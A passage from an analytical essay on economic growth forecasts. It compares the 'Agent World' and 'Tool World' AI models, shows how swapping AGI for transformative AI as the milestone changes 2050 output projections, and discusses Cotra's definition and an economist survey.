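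Growth accelerates sharply only when agents do nearly all the research. If they make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth barely improves. When their share exceeds 90 percent, the study variously puts Agent World's growth advantage by 2045 at more than 15, at least 25, and more than 30 percentage points.

The 3.8-point difference does not measure the gap between AGI and transformative AI, because Tool World contains hardly any automation. AI affects production there only by helping people discover new technology. Transformative AI short of AGI would probably take over some tasks and leave others to people. The extreme 2030 scenario includes this kind of AI, and its growth in its best year is higher than Agent World's average. Comparing AGI with AI that could do half of all work might show a much smaller difference, or a larger one if the remaining tasks were serious weak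 links.

Agent World also assumes AGI from the start, with agents able to replace people from 2025 onward. There are few agents at first, however, and in most runs growth takes 10 to 15 years to accelerate sharply. This is another case where AGI comes before transformative growth because computing power is scarce.

Several assumptions favor Agent World. Agents replace people perfectly, displaced workers cause no disruption, and AI is safe. Ideas also become harder to find at a slower rate than in most of the other models. In the equation for ideas, Sytsma's β is 1.45 or 0.55, depending on how one reads the sign of an exponent, compared with Bloom and co-authors' 3.1. But the study stops in 2045, just as growth is accelerating in the fastest runs.

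### What happens when one milestone replaces the other

Reading a forecast about AGI as a forecast about transformative AI can give a very different result. The table starts with a simple forecast in which world output grows by 3 percent a year until a milestone and then at a new rate until 2050. The milestone dates are the ones Metaculus users gave in February 2026, rounded to the year.

| Milestone | Year | Growth afterward | Where the growth rate comes from | World output in 2050 (2026 = 1) |
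|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3% | Recent trend | 2.0 |
| AGI | 2033 | 7.4% | Metaculus forecast for five years after AGI | 4.1 |
| Transformative AI | 2040 | 7.4% | The same forecast, moved to the other milestone | 3.1 |
| Transformative AI | 2040 | 20% | Cotra's definition, with AI in full use | 9.4 |

World population will probably be about a sixth larger by 2050, which lowers every figure for output per person by the same proportion.

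Replacing AGI with transformative AI as the milestone lowers forecast output in 2050 by a quarter if only the date changes, but more than doubles it if the growth rate changes too. The 20 percent growth rate in the last row is part of Cotra's definition of transformative AI, so it isn't a prediction of how fast the economy would grow after transformative AI arrives.

Cotra's definition leaves open how widely people will use the AI and how long the growth will last. Less remains open if transformative AI counts as having arrived only once the growth has appeared. Forecasting its date is then the same as forecasting the date of fast growth, and using one forecast as evidence for the other would be circular. AGI has the same problem under Nadella's growth test.

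In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 percent in the late 2040s if AI can outperform people at most tasks by 2030. The survey described what the AI could do, so the economists could doubt that it would transform the economy at all. If Karger and colleagues had called the AI "transformative" in Cotra's sense, they would have told the economists that it could produce growth of at least 20 percent, and the economists could have disagreed only about how much people would use it.
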